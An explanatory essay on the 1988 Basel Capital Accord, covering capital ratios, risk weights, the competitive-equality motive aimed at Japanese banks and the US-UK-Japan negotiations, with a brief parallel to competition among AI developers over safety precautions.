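# Competitive equality as a motive for the 1988 Basel Accord and for common AI safety standards

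## Bank capital, the 1988 Accord and the question for AI

The Basel Capital Accord of July 1988 was an agreement among the bank supervisors of twelve industrial countries on the minimum capital an international bank should hold. The supervisors said they wanted to make banks safer and to reduce the advantage of banks whose home governments let them operate with less capital than their rivals. Bankers in other countries worried most about Japanese banks, which were gaining market share. The second aim makes the Accord a possible precedent for artificial intelligence, where a company that spends heavily on safety may lose ground to one that does not.

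### What bank capital does

A bank borrows most of its money from depositors and other lenders, whom it must repay in full. The rest is its capital, which is what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has already lent it out or invested it along with the deposits. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer for the Bank of England by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against the common habit of speaking as if banks "held" capital or set it aside, like cash in a vault.

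A bank with assets of 100, mostly loans, might have borrowed 96 and have capital of 4. If loans worth 5 go bad and the bank recovers nothing, its assets fall to 95 but it still owes 96. The loss has used up all the capital, so the bank is insolvent, and the remaining loss of 1 falls on depositors or other creditors unless somebody rescues them. If the bank had instead borrowed 92 and had capital of 8, the same loss would have left it with assets of 95 and debts of 92. Its shareholders would have borne the whole loss, and the bank could have carried on with its depositors losing nothing.

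Banks expect some of their loans to fail and charge enough interest to cover those losses. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing, so it has to charge each borrower a little over 5% interest to get its £100 back. Capital is there for losses beyond the expected ones, such as those of a bad recession. These are hard to predict, so nobody can work out the right amount of capital from a bank's books. Shareholders also generally want a higher return than the bank's lenders do, which gives the bank a reason to hold less capital than its supervisor would like.

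The simplest capital ratio is capital divided by assets, here 4%. The Accord used a more elaborate one.

### The Committee and its rule

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (eleven countries, despite the name) set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, and other troubles in currency and banking markets. By 1988 its members were central bankers and bank supervisors from those countries and Luxembourg, and it met at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland.

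The Basel Committee could not make law. In its present charter, the Committee (2018) says it has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions "do not have legal force". The Accord was not a treaty and had no legal force either. The Committee agreed on a text, the governors endorsed it, and each country put it into effect in its own way, some by legislation and others through powers their supervisors already had. A bank that fell short of the minimum answered to its own supervisor, under its own country's rules. Even so, according to the Committee's own history, virtually all countries with active international banks eventually introduced the framework, whether or not they were members.

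The rule itself is in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). By the end of 1992, international banks in the member countries were to satisfy

$$\frac{\text{tier 1 capital}+\text{tier 2 capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}\geq 8\%$$

with tier 1 capital alone making up at least 4%. An interim minimum of 7.25% applied from the end of 1990.

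To get risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage for its assumed riskiness and adds up the results. The Accord had only five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Suppose that the bank with assets of 100 had spread them like this:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of its own government | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in other industrial countries | 20 | 20% | 4 |
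| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Loans to companies | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 49 |

Its capital of 4 is then 8.2% of its risk-weighted assets, and if at least half of that capital is tier 1, the bank complies. It is still a bank that a loss of 5 would ruin. The bet behind the weights is that a bank with so many government bonds and mortgages is unlikely to lose that much. Had it lent the whole 100 to companies, its ratio would be 4% and it would need twice the capital. (The 10% weight, missing from the table, was for cases that the Accord left to national choice, such as loans to some public bodies.)

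The Committee preferred this method to the simple ratio partly because it compared banking systems with different structures more fairly and did not discourage banks from owning safe assets. The method also covered commitments that do not yet appear on a bank's balance sheet. For instance, a commitment to lend a company 10 within the next two years counted as 5, and so required 0.4 of capital. The Committee admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", such as giving a loan to the soundest private company the same weight as a loan to the riskiest. The ratio dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to pay, and the Committee left the risk from changing interest rates for later work.

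Defining capital, the top half of the fraction, took more bargaining. Tier 1, or core capital, consists of shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, which are mostly retained profits shown in the published accounts. Tier 2, or supplementary capital, could count only up to the amount of tier 1. It included reserves that a bank does not publish, general provisions against future losses, certain long-term debts that rank behind other creditors, and instruments somewhere between debt and shares. The Accord's text gives one or two examples of these hybrids for each of Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

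Tier 2 also included latent reserves, the unrealized gains on shares that a bank carries on its books at their original cost. A bank that had bought shares for 10 and could now sell them for 30 had a latent reserve of 20. Because share prices can fall and a sale would be taxed, the Committee applied a 55% discount, so the bank could count 9 of the 20. One member country, which the text does not name, objected to the whole second tier and wanted an international definition of capital limited to core elements. Each government could decide which parts of tier 2 its banks could use.

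Governments could also be stricter overall. The 8% was a common minimum, and the Accord left national authorities free to set higher levels.

### The two aims in the Committee's own words

The third paragraph of the Accord names two "fundamental objectives". The first is to "strengthen the soundness and stability of the international banking system". The second is to make the framework fair and consistent enough across countries to help in "diminishing an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks".

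Both aims had been public for some time. In January 1987, when only Britain and the United States had reached an agreement, the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) argued for common requirements on "both prudential and competitive grounds", where "prudential" refers to safety. When the twelve-country proposal followed in December, the American regulators (Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve (1987)) spoke of "twin objectives".

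The second aim became more modest during the consultation. In its *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987), which went out for six months of comment, the Basel Committee wanted to "remove an important source of competitive inequality". By 11 July 1988, in the Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, "remove" had become "diminish", and the Accord kept the weaker verb a few days later. Perhaps this was only careful drafting, but "diminish" suits the text better. Governments kept their choices within tier 2, and the Committee conceded that differences in tax and accounting might still distort comparisons between different countries' banks.

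Banks and their associations had asked for various amendments, particularly to the definition of capital. According to the July note, the Committee rejected a range of these because they would either have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or altered the framework's "competitive neutrality" and so made it less acceptable to supervisors and banks elsewhere. The first reason concerns safety, and the second concerns keeping the agreement together, because a concession that suited one country's banks would have looked to the others like a new advantage for a competitor.

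Competitive worries extended even to the risk weights. In the December draft, most members favoured a low weight for claims on a bank's own government and 100%, with some exceptions, for claims on foreign governments. But the European Community, to which seven of the twelve countries belonged, was about to treat all its members' governments as domestic. A French bank could then buy German government bonds and need no capital against them, while a Canadian bank would need the full 8% for the same bonds. The Committee thought the sums involved were negligible, but the members outside the Community disliked the asymmetry and feared a competitive disadvantage.

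The final text gave the low weight to claims on every government in the OECD, the organization of industrial countries, and on a few others with special lending arrangements at the International Monetary Fund. There were also prudential arguments for this. Banking associations had pointed out that the risk of a country running short of foreign currency varies widely, and that a simple split between home and abroad ignores this. But the Committee ranked the asymmetry with the Community as the most important argument, and in its July note it called the line between favoured countries and the rest "albeit arbitrary". The wish for equal treatment therefore brought supervisors to the negotiations and also helped determine how much risk the Accord assigned to government bonds.

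### The same rule and a high enough rule

A rule can provide either competitive equality or safety without the other. Competitive equality means that no bank gains an advantage over foreign rivals because its own government's rules are laxer. It depends on the difference between countries' requirements, while safety depends on how high the requirements are. If every country required capital of 2% of assets, competition would be fair, but a loss of 3% of assets would make any bank holding only the minimum insolvent. If one country alone required 12%, its banks would be much safer, but they would have to compete with foreign banks that operated on a third of the capital or less.

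A common minimum stops a government from favouring its banks by requiring less than 8%, but the Accord still allows a government to require 10% and so put its own banks at a disadvantage. The same requirement also burdens some banks more than others. A bank already at 9% in 1988 didn't have to change anything, whereas a bank at 5% had to raise capital or shrink within four and a half years.

Cynthia Lichtenstein, a law professor at Boston College who introduced the December proposal to international lawyers, saw why governments should care about both properties at once. In *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, Lichtenstein (1988) argued that the industrial countries had a common interest in sound international banks, because those banks ran the international payments system, but that each country also had an interest in the profits of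 its own banks relative to everyone else's. Left alone, the second interest pulls standards down, a tendency that she took from Richard Dale's book on international banking regulation. The remedy in Basel was for the central banks to "burden equally" the banks under their jurisdiction. Her account of the problem holds up better than her claim that the agreement left "no room for competitive laxity", which is hard to square with the choices that it left to governments over tier 2.

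A wish for equality can explain why supervisors wanted a single number, but it does not determine what that number should be. According to the December paper, the Committee could announce a low figure that banks in all countries could meet at once or a higher one for them to reach over several years, and it chose the higher. Ten of the twelve countries backed 8%. The other two did not want to announce a figure until they had tested the framework and consulted their banks, so the Committee as a whole endorsed none until 1988. If equal treatment had been the only aim, the low figure would have achieved it sooner and more easily. The Committee's choice is therefore some evidence that safety was also a real aim, though it does not show that 8% was enough. Research on the best level of bank capital still gives far too wide a range of answers to settle the matter, according to Money and Banking's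 *Basel Endgame*, a commentary on recent American capital rules.

### The question for AI

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It gives up money, time or capability when it takes safety precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, securing it against theft, restricting what customers can do with it, or delaying its release. A rival that skips some of these precautions may get to market sooner or sell a less restricted product. AI racing is competition in which developers, or the states behind them, cut safety precautions for fear that a rival will get ahead. A developer that keeps its precautions is then in something like the position of a well-capitalized bank in the 1980s, though a bank's capital is a figure in its accounts, and what a developer gives up for safety is much harder to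 add up.

A wish for equal burdens helped to motivate the Accord. Whether it could also motivate common AI safety standards depends first on whether the developers and governments with higher costs object enough to press for a rule that binds their rivals. It also depends on how strict they would want the rule to be, because a company with this grievance could seek either a standard that raises its rivals' safety costs or permission to cut its own.

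## How a thinly capitalized bank could undercut its rivals

Competitors' main complaint against Japanese banks was about price. They argued that a bank with little capital could profit from a loan at an interest rate at which a better-capitalized bank would lose money. Whether this is true depends on what each bank pays for its debt and capital.

### The break-even loan rate

Suppose that a bank funds a loan partly with capital, a fraction *k* of the total, and borrows the rest. Its lenders charge an interest rate *d*, and its shareholders require a return *e*. To satisfy both, the bank has to charge at least

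$$r=(1-k)d+ke=d+k(e-d)$$

This break-even rate leaves out staff costs, expected loan losses and tax, all of which would raise it. Shareholders take the first losses, so they want a higher return than the bank's lenders do, and *e* is therefore larger than *d*. As a result, the more capital a bank holds against a loan, the more it must charge to break even.

In a hypothetical example, two banks borrow at 8%, and their shareholders require a 20% return. The bank with a capital ratio of 3% breaks even by charging 8.36% on its loans, because 3% of the 12-point difference is 0.36 points. The bank with a ratio of 6% must charge 8.72%. On a loan of $100 million, the thinly capitalized bank can therefore charge $360,000 less per year.

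A family choosing a mortgage might not notice a difference of 0.36 points, but a large company would, because it can ask banks in several countries for offers and one bank's money is as good as another's. McCauley and Zimmer (1991), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in *Cost of capital for industry and banks* that differences in the cost of capital matter especially in this wholesale business.

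The margins in it were thin. Ushiyama (1989), in *The International Regulations Governing the Capital Adequacy of Banks*, put the spread that Japanese banks' overseas branches were then earning on additional loans at under 1%. Suppose it was a full percentage point. The bank with 6% capital would owe its shareholders 0.72 of that point and have 0.28 left for staff, bad loans and tax. The bank with 3% would have 0.64 left. (These were the very banks that stood accused of underpricing, so other banks may have earned more.)

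The thinly capitalized bank doesn't have to cut its price. If it also charges 8.72%, its shareholders earn 32% instead of 20%. Caesar (1992) writes in *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform* that shareholders should in theory prefer a low capital ratio because the same earnings then give a higher return on each unit of capital. The bank can also grow faster. Every $1 million of profit it keeps supports about $33 million of new loans at a capital ratio of 3%, but only about $17 million at 6%.

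Banks still use this argument. In *Large Bank Capital and International Competitiveness*, the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for large American banks, compares American and European capital requirements. It argues that having to issue more equity raises a bank's costs, so the bank loses business to cheaper rivals.

### The Modigliani-Miller objection

A weak point of the example is its assumption that the shareholders of both banks require a 20% return, even though their risks differ. If each bank has loans of 100 and loses 1, the bank with capital of 3 has lost a third of its shareholders' money and the bank with capital of 6 has lost a sixth. Shareholders of the safer bank ought to accept a lower return.

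Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller made the general argument in 1958. In a market without taxes, guarantees or costs of bankruptcy, a firm's total cost of funding depends on the riskiness of what it owns and not on how it divides the bill between lenders and shareholders. Call the return that investors require on the loans themselves *a*, and suppose for simplicity that lenders charge both banks the same *d*. Shareholders then require

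$$e=d+\frac{a-d}{k}$$

and if one puts this into the formula for the break-even rate, *k* cancels out and *r* equals *a*. In the example *a* is 8.36%. When the capital ratio doubles from 3% to 6%, the shareholders' premium over the lenders' rate halves from 12 points to 6, so they require 14%. The better-capitalized bank then also breaks even at 8.36%, and it has no grievance.

Bankers generally reject this. According to the European Central Bank's (2011) summary, when regulators raised equity requirements after the 2008 crisis, the industry claimed that the return investors demand would hardly fall if a bank had less debt. If that is right, the whole gap of 0.36 points remains. If shareholders adjust by half as much as the theory predicts, and require a 17% return from the safer bank, the gap is 0.18 points.

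Even if shareholders behave exactly as Modigliani and Miller expected, two features of the real world give the thinly capitalized bank an advantage. One is tax, because a company can generally deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends. At a hypothetical tax rate of 40%, a bank must earn 33.3% on its capital before tax to give its shareholders 20% after tax. The break-even rates become 8.76% for the bank with 3% capital and 8.92% for the bank with 6% capital, whose shareholders accept 14%, so tax alone restores a gap of 0.16 percentage points.

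A thinly capitalized bank also benefits if its lenders expect the state to rescue it. They would otherwise charge a higher rate for the risk that the bank's losses will exceed its capital, which would offset some of the benefit of having so little. Lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to charge extra. The bank in effect has free insurance from the taxpayer, and the less capital it has, the more this insurance is worth.

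Caesar, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, saw signs of this in the United States. Banks and other institutions that the government backed had much less capital than insurers, securities dealers and short-term credit companies, which it did not back. Over 150 years, the capital of American banks had fallen from as much as half of their assets to well below a tenth. Both comparisons are imperfect evidence, because banks had become more efficient and most of their loans do not rise and fall in value as a securities dealer's holdings do, so they may need less capital anyway. Caesar also reports that banks with higher capital ratios tended to earn a higher return on equity, which the simple formula would not predict. But profitable banks can build up capital more easily, so this doesn't refute the formula.

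Frankel and Montgomery (1991), in *Financial Structure*, compared banks in Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. People widely believed that the authorities in all four countries would protect a large bank's creditors, though the authorities themselves rarely confirmed it. Japan's record reassured lenders most, because no bank there had failed since the war, and weak banks had merged with strong ones instead.

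Lenders do seem to have regarded Japanese banks as safe. Frankel and Montgomery scored the credit ratings of large banks' bonds at the end of 1990, giving 1 to the best grade, 2 to the next and so on. The 17 Japanese banks averaged 3.3 and the 11 American banks 7.0. Belief that Japanese banks would be rescued may have improved their ratings, but banks with steadier profits also tended to have better ratings, and the largest American banks had the most erratic profits in the comparison. A bank with a better rating can usually borrow at a lower rate, so Japanese banks may have had a lower *d* as well as a lower *k*.

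### Equal ratios, unequal costs

A common capital ratio equalizes *k* but not the borrowing rate *d* or the return shareholders require, *e*. Suppose two banks both have a ratio of 8% and borrow at 8%, but one bank's shareholders require 12% and the other's require 20%. The first breaks even at 8.32% and the second at 8.96%. This gap of 0.64 points is larger than the 0.36 points between the banks with ratios of 3% and 6% in the first example. The bank with cheaper equity can even slightly undercut the 3% bank from that example.

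The best-known estimates of the cost of bank equity in the 1980s suggest that this was a real possibility. In *Bank cost of capital and international competition*, Zimmer and McCauley (1991) used data on 34 banks from 1984 to 1990 to examine whether the cost of capital had put American banks at a disadvantage against those of five other industrial countries. They estimated the return shareholders required by dividing each bank's earnings, adjusted for inflation and accounting distortions, by the market value of its shares. By this measure, if investors pay 100 for shares that earn 3 a year, the bank's equity costs it 3%.

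*The cost of equity for global banks* (King, 2009), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, compares those results with two later sets of estimates. All figures are percentages after inflation.

| Country | Zimmer and McCauley: past earnings over share value, 1984–90 | Maccario and colleagues: forecast earnings over share value, 1993–2001 | King: risk relative to the stock market, 1993–2001 |
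|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.1 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| Germany | 6.9 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| United Kingdom | 9.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Canada | 10.3 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| United States | 11.9 | 8.8 | 10.4 |

On Zimmer and McCauley's figures, equity cost American banks 8.8 percentage points more than it cost Japanese banks. If an American and a Japanese bank borrowed at the same rate and both funded 8% of each loan with shares, the American bank would have to charge 0.70 points more. If shares made up only the 4% that the Accord required as tier 1, and the rest of their capital cost both banks the same, it would still have to charge 0.35 points more. Even with equal capital ratios, the Japanese bank would therefore have almost exactly the same advantage as the bank in the first example that had half its rival's capital.

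Modigliani and Miller's reasoning implies that shareholders in thinly capitalized banks should want a higher return than others, but shareholders in Japanese banks seem to have wanted the lowest of all. Perhaps they counted on the state to support the banks, or did not think the banks were thinly capitalized. The measure may also be wrong, because earnings divided by share value equal the return investors require only if they expect no growth. Investors who think a bank's profits will double will pay a high price for its shares today, so its equity will look cheap on this measure even if they want a return of 12% a year.

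Differences in accounting rules also complicate comparisons of share prices. At the end of 1988, the reported price of shares in Tokyo was 54.3 times annual earnings. *Were Japanese Stock Prices Too High?* estimates that it would have been 32.1 times under American accounting rules, which raises earnings from 1.8% to 3.1% of price for the exchange as a whole. The paper also finds that accounting cannot explain why Japanese shares rose so sharply in the mid-1980s. Either investors had begun to accept lower returns or they expected faster growth.

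King's own estimates reverse the ranking and make Japanese equity the most expensive of the five. King used the capital asset pricing model, which infers the required return from how strongly a bank's shares move with the stock market and how much more shares have historically earned than government bonds. That premium was 10 percentage points in Japan and 6.7 in the United States, so the method tends to produce a high figure for Japan. The estimates also cover the years after the Tokyo market collapsed, and cannot show that Zimmer and McCauley were wrong about the 1980s. But the method used for the middle column still put Japan far below the other countries in those later years, which means the choice of method can move a country from one end of the table to the other.

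McCauley and Zimmer argued that even if Japanese share prices were a bubble, it was one from which Japanese companies "could and did remove cash", mainly by selling bonds that carried a right to buy or convert into shares. A company that sells shares at a high price raises money cheaply even if the buyers have misjudged its prospects. They estimated that Japanese banks' cost of equity rose considerably when the market fell in 1990 but was still only about a third of the American level.

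### How fast Japanese banks grew, and why

Japanese banks accounted for less than 20% of international lending in the early 1980s and for 36% at their peak in 1989. The 1989 figure, from *The return of Japanese banks* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is their share of all cross-border claims held by banks that reported to the BIS. It somewhat overstates their international lending because the statistics include business between offices of the same bank, and Japanese banks at the time also used their overseas offices to fund loans to borrowers in Japan.

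Japanese banks also grew quickly inside the United States. Scher and Beechler's *Japanese Banking in the United States* reports that their share of lending to American companies, states, cities and individuals rose from 6.5% in 1985 to 11.8% in 1990. McCauley and Zimmer, who counted only commercial loans booked in the country, found that a sample of Japanese banks almost tripled their share between March 1984 and March 1989, while large American banks lost 36% of theirs.

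How thin the Japanese banks' capital was depends on whether one counts their latent reserves, which included unrealized gains on securities. Using figures published in May 1988, Ushiyama gives two capital ratios for each of twelve city banks, which were big commercial banks with branches across Japan. Under the regular rule, which compared the capital in a bank's accounts with its total assets, the ratios ran from 2.65% to 3.46%. Under a supplementary rule that added all the latent reserves, they ran from 8.8% to 11.9%. Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank, for example, had 885 billion yen of capital in its accounts in September 1987 and more than 4 trillion yen of unrealized gains on securities. An American competitor could cite the lower ratios as evidence that the banks had hardly any capital, and a Japanese banker could cite the higher ones in reply. The Accord later let banks count part of the gains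 as capital.

National capital ratios from these years are hard to compare fairly. The General Accounting Office (1991), the audit agency of the US Congress, explained that before the Accord each supervisor oversaw its banks under its own domestic rules, so two countries' ratios could measure different things. German law even allowed banks to keep some reserves out of their published accounts.

Still, Japan's own supervisors do not seem to have disputed the main charge. According to Ushiyama, they recognized that Japan regulated its banks more loosely than several other leading countries did and that Japanese banks had expanded rapidly abroad. In May 1985 a Japanese government commission had proposed that banks reach a capital ratio of 4% by 1990, or 6% if they had overseas branches, with part of the value of their securities counting towards the higher figure. The Americans and the British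 complained in particular that Japanese banks' overseas branches lent very cheaply to developing countries, which in their view cut other banks' earnings and forced them to lend less. Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), a study of bank share prices, likewise says that lower funding costs won Japanese banks more than a third of international lending.

But lax capital rules were only one possible source of such an advantage. Japanese banks had other reasons to grow, including cheap equity, if the estimates are right. McCauley and Zimmer tested this idea with banks from six countries. For each country, they calculated the loan spread that would just cover the cost of equity and compared it with the change in the banks' share of American commercial lending. Banks with low required spreads gained share at the expense of banks with high ones. However, six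 countries is a small sample, and the required spread depends on a bank's capital ratio as well as the return its shareholders want, so the test cannot separate the effect of lax rules from that of cheap equity. The returns alone don't predict which banks gained share, either. Canadian banks gained share and British banks lost it, although Canadian equity was slightly more expensive in the estimates for 1984 to 1990.

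McCauley and Zimmer attributed cheap equity partly to high national savings. Money moves between countries' bond markets fairly easily, but most people and institutions buy shares at home, because foreign companies are harder to judge and rules often restrict what large investors may own. When a country saves a lot, the money therefore builds up in its own stock market and raises share prices, an effect that rules about capital ratios would not change.

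The stronger yen also helped Japanese banks climb the world rankings. Scher and Beechler, who drew on interviews with 62 Japanese bankers and officials, date the banks' rise into the top rank to the Plaza Accord of September 1985, an agreement among leading industrial countries after which the yen doubled in value. Part of the rise came from converting yen assets into dollars. A bank with 24 trillion yen in assets has $100 billion at 240 yen to the dollar and $200 billion at 120, even if it makes no new loans. By 1988 the world's seven largest banks by assets were Japanese, as were 17 of the largest 25.

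A stronger yen also let Japanese banks lend more abroad. Their capital was in yen, and a $1 million loan that had counted as 240 million yen of assets now counted as 120 million. At the same capital ratio, a given amount of capital could support twice as many dollars of lending.

Japanese banks' customers were moving abroad at the same time. Japanese companies invested more than five times as much in foreign businesses in fiscal 1989 as in 1985, as manufacturers built factories overseas to escape the high yen and the threat of trade sanctions. The banks followed, partly because they feared losing their best clients to foreign competitors. Between 1984 and 1990 they increased their branches and representative offices in the United States from 85 to 180. American banks, meanwhile, had problems of their own making. The debt crisis in developing countries damaged the largest of them in the early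 1980s, and their credit ratings fell for most of the decade.

Frankel and Montgomery judged Japan's banking system the most heavily regulated of the four they studied, with strict limits on what each type of bank could do and where it could open branches. Some of this regulation may have lowered the banks' costs, since Japan also kept more controls than the others on the interest that banks could pay depositors, and such controls hold down *d*.

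Frankel and Montgomery's figures on bank size make it hard to attribute most of the Japanese banks' growth to the capital rules. By 1989 the eight largest Japanese banks had more assets than the eight largest banks of Germany, Britain and the United States put together. But Japan's economy had also grown fast. Relative to national income, large German and Japanese banks had grown at about the same rate over the previous two decades, and both groups had more than doubled in size. The German banks grew this much even though their equity cost more than twice as much as Japanese equity, according to Zimmer and McCauley's estimates for the late 1980s.

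## How a United States capital rule became an international accord

The American rule that grew into the Accord began as a response to bad loans in Latin America. On 12 August 1982, Mexico's finance minister told the American authorities and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that his country could not make a payment due four days later on its debt of $80 billion. By October 1983, 27 countries owing a total of $239 billion had rescheduled their bank debts or were doing so, according to a history of the crisis by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits. Mexico, Brazil, Venezuela and Argentina alone owed commercial banks $176 billion.

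### The debt crisis and the IMF's money

The largest American banks had lent more than they could afford to lose. Gibbs (1984), in *A Regional Bank's Perspective*, estimated that 180 American banks took part in restructuring Mexico's debt, but nine of them held just over half of the $27 billion or more at stake. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the nine largest banks' loans to Mexico, Brazil and Argentina exceeded their combined equity capital. *Debt Relief*, a book on how creditors dealt with such debts, puts the nine banks' loans to all of Latin America at 177% of their capital in 1982. At that level, a loss of 57 cents on every dollar lent to the region would have wiped out their capital.

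The American government wanted the IMF to lend to the debtor countries, which could then keep paying the banks. The IMF needed more money from its members to do this, and Congress had to approve the American contribution. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes how much resistance the request met. In December 1982, with millions out of work and thousands of small firms going bankrupt, House Banking Committee chairman Fernand St Germain doubted that "an international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers" would be popular.

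But refusing to increase the IMF's funds was risky too. More economic turmoil abroad would hurt American exporters, and the CIA's *Mexico, Brazil, Argentina* warned that the economic adjustments facing the debtors might at worst provoke a backlash against Western governments and banks. Congress eventually agreed to the increase in exchange for stricter regulation of American banks, which made the increase easier to defend to voters.

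### The bankers' objection and the 1983 Act

Neither the banks nor their regulators were keen on the stricter regulation. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned against going too far and argued that extra capital requirements would weaken American banks against foreign competitors. The regulators tried to head off legislation with a five-point plan that offered more analysis and disclosure but no formal capital standard. Bankers rejected even this plan, and the vice chairman of Chase Manhattan called tighter controls on foreign lending "unwise, unnecessary and counterproductive".

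The bankers then successfully challenged the regulators' authority to set capital levels under existing law. In Blom's account, this tipped the balance in Congress towards a strict new law. Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act in November 1983.

The capital provisions of the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 are now section 3907 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. Regulators "shall cause banking institutions to achieve and maintain adequate capital" by setting minimum levels. They may also set a minimum for an individual bank, and that power settled the bankers' legal challenge. If a bank falls short, its regulator may treat the shortfall as an unsafe practice, order the bank to submit a plan for reaching the minimum, and enforce the order.

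Congress responded to the complaint about foreign rivals in the same section by telling the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to "encourage governments, central banks, and regulatory authorities" in the other main banking countries to maintain and, where necessary, strengthen the capital of banks that lend internationally.

These two instructions differed greatly in force. Regulators could compel an American bank to raise capital, but Volcker could only try to persuade foreign governments to require the same of their banks. The section contains no deadline for this effort and no penalty for foreign banks whose governments refused. American banks would have needed the capital even if Volcker had persuaded nobody, because Congress did not make the domestic rule depend on success abroad. The bankers' argument about foreign competition therefore led to a diplomatic effort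 on their behalf, but not to any relief from the requirement.

The Act imposed other burdens besides capital requirements. The General Accounting Office's *International Banking* (1986) lists several, including special reserves against loans to countries that had stopped paying. When regulators judged such loans impaired, a bank generally had to set aside 10% of their value from its income at first, and 15% more in later years if necessary. These reserves did not count as capital. Banks also had to report their foreign loans every quarter instead of twice a year, and to spread most of the fees they earned for rescheduling a loan over its remaining life. Some banks had been booking the whole fee at once, which made rescheduled loans look profitable.

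### Volcker's proposal and the agreement with Britain

Congress mostly lost interest in bank capital after passing the Act, and Volcker took the matter to the Basel Committee. He presented his plans for an international agreement in March 1984. An insider later told the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, whom Blom quotes, that the plans were "greeted with a yawn".

The other members had some reason to be bored. They had already tried to make their capital measures comparable, and had produced a definition of capital with six tiers and a list of seven risk categories. Each country could fit whatever its banks already counted as capital into the definition, so none had to change anything. Members also disagreed about whether they needed formal international standards, and the European Community was working on its own standards.

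In January 1986, American regulators proposed a new domestic standard that would weight assets by risk and cover banks' fast-growing off-balance-sheet commitments. American banks objected that the standard would put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks and against American financial firms that were not banks. In *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, a study of Japan's part in the Accord, Tamura (2005) says that this resistance convinced the regulators that their domestic reform was politically feasible only if other countries did something similar.

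The Americans looked for a country that already had a similar system, rather than return to the Basel Committee, where progress was slow, or impose the standard at home and put up with the protests. They found Britain. The Bank of England had adopted risk weights earlier, and the Americans had partly modelled their proposal on its system.

The Bank of England had its own reasons to cooperate. The "Big Bang", a sweeping deregulation of the City of London's securities markets, was due in October 1986, and the Bank wanted a common way of dealing with the new off-balance-sheet business. It also disliked the standard taking shape in the European Community, and an agreement with the Americans would help it resist that standard. British banks also faced competition from thinly capitalized Japanese banks.

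That autumn Brian Quinn of the Bank of England and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began to negotiate. Their risk weights were similar, but they disagreed about what counted as capital. Only the Americans accepted certain convertible bonds, and only the British accepted some kinds of perpetual preferred stock. Quinn and Taylor settled this by dividing capital into two classes. The first class consisted of ordinary shares, retained profits and other funds that could absorb losses at once, and it counted without limit. The disputed instruments went into the second class, which counted only up to a limit that depended on the amount of the first. The Accord's tier 1 and tier 2 came from this arrangement, which was a much simplified version of the Committee's old tiers.

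The two countries announced their agreement in January 1987 and invited others to join. In March they extended it to swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange, for example, fixed interest payments for variable ones. But the agreement did little to satisfy American bankers. Ira Stepanian, the president of the Bank of Boston, complained that it left out a large part of world banking, including Japan, which had seven of the ten largest banks. The agreement would put American and British banks on more equal terms with each other, but both would still face Japanese competitors that held less capital.

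The regulators seem to have agreed with him. Lichtenstein explained at the time that they accepted the new standard would be difficult to carry out unless Japan and the rest of Western Europe adopted it too. The American agencies published draft rules for comment but delayed the final ones until more countries had joined.

### The threat to close New York and London

The invitation to join came with an implied market-access threat, a warning that firms from countries outside an agreement may be shut out of an important market. New York and London were the world's two most important banking centres. If the Americans and the British allowed only banks under an equivalent capital standard to do business there, other countries' banks would have to meet the standard or give up much of their international business.

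The threat to Japan soon became more concrete. Blom reports that American authorities postponed licences for several Japanese banks seeking to enter the American market, while American and British policymakers urged Japan to comply. According to Tamura, Japanese banks took the danger seriously and thought exclusion would be a disaster for their international operations. They disliked the agreement but saw no choice except to negotiate for better terms.

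It is hard to tell whether the Americans would have carried out the threat. When they warned foreign banks about the risk-weighted standard, they had not yet finalized it for their own. Japanese banks also accounted for more than a third of international lending and had become important lenders to American companies, so excluding them would have hurt those companies too. But a Japanese bank with branches in New York had a lot to lose even if exclusion was unlikely.

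The Americans had approached Japan before they announced anything. In November 1986 Gerald Corrigan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked Toyoo Gyoten, a vice minister at Japan's Ministry of Finance, to send officials to discuss cooperation on capital rules. Three officials came to dinner at the New York Fed in early December. Corrigan told them that an agreement with Britain was coming and asked whether Japan might be interested in joining. He gave few details, and they went home without making a commitment.

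Japanese bankers suspected that the agreement was really meant to slow their growth by taking away their cheap funding. Some blamed a "Japan-bashing mood" in the United States. Mitsui Bank, whose president then chaired the Japanese bankers' federation, sent the three governments a more careful reply. It argued that Japanese banks could use unrealized gains on their shares to cover losses, that they generally lent against mortgages or other property, and that their supervisors constantly monitored the quality of their loans. Tamura finds these arguments unconvincing because the banks were not meeting Japan's own capital rules.

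The Ministry of Finance, which would have to negotiate, was less hostile than the banks. Scholars disagree about its motives. Tamura, who interviewed former officials, argues that some of them worried about how little capital the banks held against their foreign loans and welcomed outside pressure as a way to make the banks raise more.

### Japan's price

Japan most wanted latent reserves to count as capital. Its own rules already let banks count 70% of the unrealized gains on their shares, and it asked for the same treatment internationally. The British and the Americans had excluded such gains from their agreement.

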